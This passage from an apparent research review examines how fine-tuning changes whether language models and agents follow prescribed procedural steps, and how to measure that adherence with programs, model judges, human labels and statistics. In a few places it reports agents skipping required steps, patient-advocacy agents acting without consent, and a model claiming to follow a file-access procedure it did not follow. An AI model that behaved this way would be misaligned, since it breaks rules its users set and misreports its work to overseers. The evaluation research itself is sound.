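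Giving a model the correct state and asking for only the missing step would test whether it can do that step. Pushkin and Abbé ran a similar test with puzzles solved one move at a time, and o4-mini still made errors at certain positions, which suggests that it was unable to do those steps. If a model reliably does the step when asked for it alone, something other than inability causes the omission.

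### Training rewarded only the answer

If rewards cause models to leave out steps, training should gradually remove steps that don't affect the answer and keep those that do. The maths model whose solutions jumped to the correct result fits this prediction, especially since scoring the whole solution made the jumps much rarer.

In further evidence, Fu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning that rewarded correct maths answers reduced Qwen2.5-7B's full compliance on MathIF from 16.0% to 10.5%. When they added a small reward for marking off the reasoning, compliance fell only to 14.5%, though this reward did not help consistently in the other models.

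But supervised fine-tuning on long traces, which involves no reward, lowered compliance in the same model even further. The chemistry fine-tuning that removed reasoning traces also involved no reward. A broader version of the explanation, that training put no pressure on the model to keep the behaviour, covers all these cases. It is still incomplete, because GPT-6 Astra became better at following instructions about its trace during reinforcement learning, apparently without significant direct pressure to do so.

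Output length may also matter. When Fu and colleagues continued training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with answer-only rewards, full compliance rose from 17.1% to 19.0% with a limit of 1,000 tokens per response and fell to 14.3% with a limit of 8,000. Maths accuracy fell with the shorter limit and rose with the longer one. The changes in compliance amount to only 8 and 12 problems, so they are suggestive at best.

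Researchers could test the reward's effect by training two copies of a model on tasks with a required check that never changes the answer, and rewarding only one copy for doing the check. The AgentLTL experiment did not include this comparison.

### The step looks unnecessary

If a model skips steps because it judges them unnecessary, it should skip them mainly on easy cases and lose little by doing so. GPT-5 mini behaved somewhat like this, skipping bug reproduction more often on easy issues. Liu and colleagues suggest that the description of an easy issue probably contained everything needed to find the bug.

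The patient-advocacy agents did the reverse. They broke rules more often in hard cases, and doing so saved them no work. An agent has little basis for judging a patient's consent unnecessary, so more plausibly it did not recognise that it needed permission. The DeepSeek coding agents resolved fewer issues when they had no plan, so if they skipped phases in those cases because they judged them unnecessary, they were often wrong.

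An experimenter could change only the stated purpose of the step. For example, one prompt might explain that the reproduction test will stay in the project to catch future bugs, while another emphasises the test equally strongly without giving a reason. If only the explanation reduces omissions, the agent had probably been skipping the test because it treated the test as unnecessary.

### Where the cases differ

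No single explanation fits every case, partly because the studies measured different things.

| Case | Evidence | Form or content | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic procedures | Text | Content | Different models |
| *ReasonIF* | Text | Mostly form | Different models, and one before and after tuning |
| MathIF | Text | Mostly form | Different models, and some before and after training |
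| Coding plans | Tool calls | Content | Different models with changed plans |
| Patient advocacy | Actions and messages | Content | Different models |
| AgentLTL | Tool calls | Content | One model before and after tuning |
| Chemistry fine-tuning | Text | Form | Four models before and after tuning |

The best direct evidence on loss of influence and on reasoning training comes from rules about form, such as the use of commas and capital letters. These findings may overstate how often reasoning makes a model skip a prescribed step, because Senthil Kumar's results suggest that reasoning may even help with instructions that need planning, as many procedures do.

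Instructions may lose influence over agents more easily than the text experiments suggest, because much of an agent's context is tool output, which does not repeat the procedure the way a model's own numbered steps do. A reader can find a missing action in a log of tool calls, but cannot tell from the log whether the agent forgot it or decided against it.

Only the before-and-after comparisons can show what a particular kind of training changed.

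### What each kind of training changed

The table gives one result for each kind of training. The rows use different tests, so the sizes of the changes cannot be compared. For instruction tuning, Munjal and colleagues scored only the models' answers.

| Training | Model | Compliance or form | Task performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | Eight pretrained models | Not measured | Mixed |
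| Supervised, traces edited to obey an instruction | GPT-OSS-20B | 11% → 44% of traces | 77% → 68% |
| Supervised, one reasoning template | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0% → 100% complete outputs | Judged quality 0.828 → 0.912 |
| Supervised, long reasoning traces | Qwen2.5-7B | 16.0% → 7.9% of problems | 13.6% → 23.1% |
| Supervised, answers without traces | Qwen3-8B | 73% → 0% valid traces | 28.9% → 54.1% |
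| Reinforcement learning, answers only | Qwen2.5-7B | 16.0% → 10.5% of problems | 13.6% → 28.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, steps and answers | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Score 0.562 → 0.775 | 13.4% → 57.2% |

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each raised compliance in some cases and lowered it in others, so the choice of method alone does not determine the result. Compliance rose when the examples or rewards included the required behaviour and fell when they left it out. Task performance improved in most rows either way, so a developer who tracks only accuracy could miss a drop in compliance.

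## How to measure adherence

To measure how fine-tuning changed adherence, a developer has to count how often the model takes each step, both with and without an instruction to take it. The design below uses the pens-and-notebooks problem as its main example, with an added rule that the model must redo the computation if its check fails.

### Steps that a checker can decide

The evaluator first writes the procedure as separate steps. Each step needs a condition for when it applies and a test for whether the model did it.

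| Step | Applies | Counts as done if the reply |
|---|---|---|
| List the quantities | Always | gives the prices, the number of items and the amounts paid and returned before any calculation |
| Compute | Always | works out a number of notebooks |
| Check | Always | puts that number back into the problem and compares the totals |
| Compute again | If the check shows a mismatch | contains a new calculation after the check |
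| Answer | Always | states the number after the other steps |

The tests check content because, as the arithmetic procedures showed, a step marker is weak evidence that a model did the step. The conditions ensure that a step the model reasonably skipped does not count as an omission. In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) scored coding agents on 256 rules in this way. They marked each rule as a pass, a fail or "not applicable", and left the last group out of the calculation.

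Conditional steps can make models' scores hard to compare. A model that skips the check never finds a mismatch, so "compute again" never applies to it, and models end up scored on different sets of steps. Huang and colleagues therefore also compared their 12 models on only the cases where every model had a clear pass or fail, 73% of the total. When one missing file made several dependent rules fail, they kept the most serious failure and marked the rest as not applicable.

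A person should read the finished list, especially if a model wrote it. When Sharma and colleagues had a model extract rules from agents' instructions, some rules ended up in two categories, so an agent could lose points twice for one mistake. They checked ten extracted rules against the instructions and found nine fully correct. The tenth was missing part of its condition, which can make correct behaviour look like an omission.

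### Competence on each step alone

A model may omit a step because it cannot do it, so the evaluator also tests each step on its own. To test the checking step, the prompt could state that Mira bought five notebooks and seven pens and ask whether this fits the problem. Half of the prompts should state a wrong result, because otherwise a model that approves everything would get full marks. The evaluator should run these tests both before and after fine-tuning, since fine-tuning can also change how well the model performs each step.

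Order needs a separate test, because models that are better at filling in missing steps or finding wrong ones are not always better at putting steps in order. *STEPBENCH* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used 6,885 wikiHow procedures to test whether models could fill in a missing step, find a wrong one and put shuffled steps in order. Gemini 3 Flash was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at the first two tasks but worse at ordering. Even GPT-5.6 Sol restored the original order in only 63.0% of procedures, and in 33.1% of those with nine or more steps. These models had to work out the order themselves, which is harder than following an order that the prompt states.

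### Two models, with and without the instruction

The main experiment tests the starting model and the tuned model, each with and without the instruction. The invented figures below are the share of replies in each condition that contain a real check.

| | Without the instruction | With the instruction | Response to the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60% | 70% | +10 points |
| Tuned model | 93% | 95% | +2 points |

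Training made the model check its work more often but reduced the effect of asking it to. With the instruction, the share of replies that included a check rose from 70% to 95%. Without it, the share rose from 60% to 93%, so the effect of the instruction shrank from 10 points to 2. An evaluator who ran only the prompts with the instruction might conclude that training had made the model better at following it. The tuned model suits a user who only wants checked answers, but these results are very little evidence of whether it would follow instructions to take other steps.

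*Harness-IF* is the closest precedent for separating these two quantities. Huang and colleagues ran nine models on the tasks with a rule withheld to find the agents' default behaviour, then separately scored the rules that go against it. All 12 models in the main test scored 3.6 to 7.4 points lower on those rules than on the full set. However, they took the default from the majority of the nine models, only five of which were in the main test, and for some rules from their own judgement. Running every model without the instruction gives each one its own baseline. *ReasonIF* did something similar by basing its word limits on traces written without the instruction.

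For each model, the two prompts should differ only in the instruction. In *RealControlBench* (2026), for example, one prompt contains just the question, and the other adds a sentence such as "Answer in lowercase". Both models should also have the same chat format, output format, temperature and token limit. The GSM8K comparison of pretrained and tuned models did not meet this standard, since only the tuned models had to reply in JSON. A third prompt with an irrelevant instruction of similar length is a useful control, because in the coding experiments by Ghoshal and colleagues, even a comment about type hints raised a pretrained model's score.

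### The ceiling, and how a different step avoids it

The tuned model in the example started at 93%, so it could not have gained more than 7 points. The small change in its score may mean that it ignores the instruction, or only that it had little room to improve.

Which model responds more to the instruction depends on the scale. The instruction reduces the share of replies without a check from 40% to 30% in the starting model and from 7% to 5% in the tuned model. In percentage points, the starting model's change is five times as large (10 points versus 2). As a proportion of omissions, the tuned model's change is slightly larger (29% versus 25%). In odds, meaning replies with a check divided by replies without one, the starting model's change is slightly larger (a factor of 1.56 versus 1.43).

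A better solution is to ask for a step that neither model usually takes, such as a rough estimate before the calculation. Here are three possible outcomes, again with invented numbers.

| | Estimate without the instruction | Estimate with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4% | 44% |
| Tuned model, outcome A | 5% | 15% |
| Tuned model, outcome B | 5% | 45% |
| Tuned model, outcome C | 5% | 70% |

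In outcome A, training made the model less responsive to this instruction, so it probably learned a fixed routine that includes a check. In outcome B, it learned to check and otherwise responds as before. In outcome C, it got better at following instructions about steps, and the 2-point response in the first experiment was a ceiling effect. Outcome A could also mean that the tuned model has lost the ability to make an estimate, so the competence test has to show that both models can make one.

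Another option is to tell the models to leave out the check, because a 93% checking rate has plenty of room to fall. If the tuned model still checks in 90% of replies, it is checking out of habit despite the instruction. But this tests a prohibition, and a model may follow prohibitions more or less reliably than requests to include a step.

The estimate must not appear in the fine-tuning examples, and the evaluation should also include whole procedures that differ from those examples in their steps, order and branches. The developer can ensure this for the fine-tuning data but usually not for the starting model's earlier training data. Using recently written procedures reduces that problem. Rahmani and colleagues collected 214 that appeared in 2026, after the release of 11 of their 12 models. Scores and rankings stayed about the same, so the models had probably not relied much on memorised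 articles.

### What to report

A strict pass means the model did every applicable step, in order. The share of applicable steps done gives credit for partial adherence. Neither measure is enough alone. If a model does each of four steps 90% of the time, independently, its share is 90% but its strict pass rate is only 66%. A second model that always does three of the steps but never does the check has a share of 75% and a strict pass rate of zero. The report should also include the rate for each step, which shows that the second model's only fault is always skipping the check.

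A step should count as an order error only if it is present but in the wrong place. Otherwise one omission counts twice, as it did in the compliance score for coding plans. A weighted total like AgentLTL's is convenient as a training reward, but it doesn't show which step is missing.

Adherence and the outcome also belong in one table. Suppose 200 replies divide as follows.

| | All applicable steps, in order | A step missing or out of order |
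|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 110 | 60 |
| Wrong answer | 14 | 16 |

Accuracy is 85% and the strict pass rate is 62%. Those two percentages aren't enough to work out how many right answers are missing a step, because the number of replies that are both correct and complete could be anywhere from 94 to 124. The table shows that 60 of the 170 right answers, or 35%, were missing a step.

### Programs, model judges and people

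A program is the best way to check anything that leaves a definite trace, such as a tool call or a number. It applies the same test every time, but it finds only the faults its author thought of.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) compares programs with model judges on a simulated customer-support desk. A script handled each case correctly, and Mohammadi then inserted one fault at a time, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. This gave 300 faulty runs and 100 clean ones without human labels.

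| Checker | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Program with eight rules | 66.7% | 0% |
| 14-billion-parameter model that sees only the request and reply | 61.3% | 33% |
| The same model, told to check every step | 85.7% | 0% |
| 8-billion-parameter model, told to check every step | 99.0% | 100% |

The program caught every skipped eligibility check. It missed every case where the agent looked up the order again instead of reading the refund policy, and every invented promise in a reply, because no rule covered these faults. A rule requiring the full sequence of tools would have caught all the missing policy lookups, but it also flagged 27 of 47 runs by a real agent that the original rules had passed. Some of the flagged runs may have been harmless variations.

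The 8-billion-parameter judge caught the most faults but was useless because it flagged nearly everything. The judge that saw only the reply was less obviously misleading. For the four types of fault that left the reply unchanged, it flagged 34 to 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the type. But it flagged exactly the same share of the clean runs they came from, so it had detected none of these faults. Mohammadi recommends subtracting the rate for clean runs from the rate for faulty runs.

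When the larger model checked every step, it caught all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged, but only 9 of 50 invented promises. It also did worse on real faults, flagging 6 of 13 faulty runs by a real agent in a later test. An evaluator who tests a judge only on inserted faults may therefore overestimate how well it catches real ones.

Other researchers compared model judges with people. *iPrefBench* (2026) did so for agents that operate a phone, and Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, for coding agents. The next table includes κ (kappa), which corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

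κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

| What the judge decided | Compared with | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single criteria for a phone agent (*iPrefBench*) | One person per run | 95.7% | 0.89 |
| Whether a coding agent read the right files (Do and colleagues) | Majority of three people | 85.0–96.5% | – |
| Whether it met the task's requirements (Do and colleagues) | Majority of three people | 68.5–72.0% | – |
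| Rules for a coding agent (Huang and colleagues) | Human reference labels | 69.0% | 0.52 |
| The same kind of rules (Huang and colleagues) | Another model judge | 62.1% | 0.16 |
| Whether an answer about code had support (Elkoussy and Perez) | A program | 77.6% | 0.09 |

The last row shows why raw agreement can mislead. In the experiment by Elkoussy and Perez, the program accepted 20.9% of the answers and the judge 6.4%. Two checkers accepting answers at random at those rates would agree 75.4% of the time, mostly by both rejecting, so the observed agreement of 77.6% is hardly better than chance. The program and the judge also tested slightly different things, since the program checked only the names of files and functions, while the judge required support for every factual claim.

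Do and colleagues attribute the low agreement on task requirements to the need to follow every action through a long log. Asking a judge about one step at a time might therefore help, but it may not be enough. Huang and colleagues asked their judge about single rules, and it still disagreed with the human labels on almost a third of them.

Human labels are the usual standard, but people can judge only what they see. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, asked six models to open files one at a time. With the default wording, none of them did so in any of 60 sessions, though Claude Sonnet 4 promised to each time. Nine people who read only the text of 15 compliant sessions did not identify any of them as compliant. The tool log shows in which sessions the model complied. Shin also planted errors in the files. An agent that reports one must have obtained the file's contents, though perhaps not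 by opening the files one at a time.

Human labels are more useful for testing a judge when people label independently of it and the sample includes enough runs that the judge passed. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three experts labelled 100 trajectories without seeing the judge's verdicts, using exactly the information the judge had. *Skill Coverage* (2026) compares people with one another first, then with the judge, and fixes the judge's prompt before using it on the full set. Sharma and colleagues checked the judge on 13 reported violations and only 2 passes. That is a reasonable test for false alarms, but two passes are far too few to show how often the judge misses violations.

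The sample should come from all four conditions, because a judge's errors affect the comparison between them. If a judge recognises a share *a* of real checks and wrongly accepts a share *b* of replies without one, then

measured rate = a × true rate + b × (1 − true rate)

With *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.2, the starting model's true rates of 60% and 70% are measured as 62% and 69%, so a 10-point difference shrinks to 7. If the judge's error rates are the same in every condition, every difference shrinks by the same factor. But if the tuned model has learned to write a "Check" heading in every reply, and the judge often accepts a bare heading, then *b* is higher for the tuned model only, and the judge's scores will show an improvement that didn't happen.

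None of these checkers can detect a step that the model carried out without writing it down, and a correct answer is poor evidence that the model carried it out. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) measured how much a model relied on earlier reasoning in ways that its written argument did not account for, and found only a weak or inconsistent link with whether the answer was right. If the user asked to see the step, leaving it out is an omission even if the model carried it out internally. If the user only wanted the model to consider something, "not shown" is a more accurate label than "not done".

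### How many runs, and of how many problems

Suppose a model includes the check in 60% of 200 replies without the instruction and in 75% of 200 replies with it. If all the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 200 + 0.75 × 0.25 / 200) ≈ 0.046

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 9 points, on each side of the 15-point difference, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 24 points.

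Comparing two responses takes many more runs than measuring one, because the comparison combines the sampling errors of all four conditions. In the main example, the responses of 10 and 2 points differ by 8. With 200 independent runs per condition, the margin of error for this difference is about 10 points, so the experiment would not show that the tuned model responds less. Reducing the margin to 4 points would take about 1,350 runs per condition.

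Repeated runs of one problem are not independent. For example, a model may check its work on almost every attempt at a difficult problem and on almost none at an easy one. After two or three attempts at the same problem, further attempts add little information about how the model handles problems in general. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that treating each attempt as a new task is an easy mistake to overlook because it changes only the standard error, not the average.

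The design effect, a formula from survey sampling that *GYROval* (2026) applies to language models, gives the size of the problem:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (m − 1)

Here *m* is the number of runs per problem, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same problem. *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office agents, found a correlation of 0.48 in a pilot. If the 200 runs are five attempts at each of 40 problems, the design effect is 1 + 0.48 × 4 = 2.92. The 200 runs then carry about as much information as 68 independent ones. The margin grows from 9 points to 15.5, so the 15-point difference is no longer distinguishable from zero.

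That calculation assumes different problems in the two conditions. Using the same problems in both is usually much better, because the evaluator can take the difference within each problem, which cancels out much of the variation in difficulty. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out this paired method for comparing two models, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends it to larger groups, such as a starting model and several tuned versions. For the four-condition design, the evaluator calculates this for each problem:

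(tuned with − tuned without) − (starting with − starting without)

The average over problems is the change in response, and the spread between problems gives its standard error.

*Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) had five attempts at each of 15 tasks. Intervals that treated those attempts as independent were typically about 1.5 times too narrow. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software package for such calculations, reports that correct standard errors can be more than three times as large as the usual ones. Adding problems helps more than adding attempts at the same problems. *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum, because the standard corrections tend to understate the error when there are fewer.

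The independent-runs formula can also overstate the noise when the evaluator only wants to know how a model does on a fixed set of tasks. NIST's *New Report*, which announced statistical guidance in February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on similar questions in general. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent made four attempts at each of 128 tasks in a session. It nearly always failed or nearly always succeeded at a given task, so repeating the same tasks would change the total very little. The standard error for such a repeat was 1.01 points, while the independent-runs formula gave 1.75. For new tasks of the same kind, the design effect implies a standard error of about 3 points. An evaluator who claims that a model follows procedures in general needs this larger figure.

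Results from a single tuned model apply only to that model, no matter how many replies the developer samples. Repeating the fine-tuning from the same starting model, with the same examples in a different order, might produce a model that checks its work more or less often. To make a claim about the training method, the developer has to repeat the training several times and treat each tuned model as a single observation.
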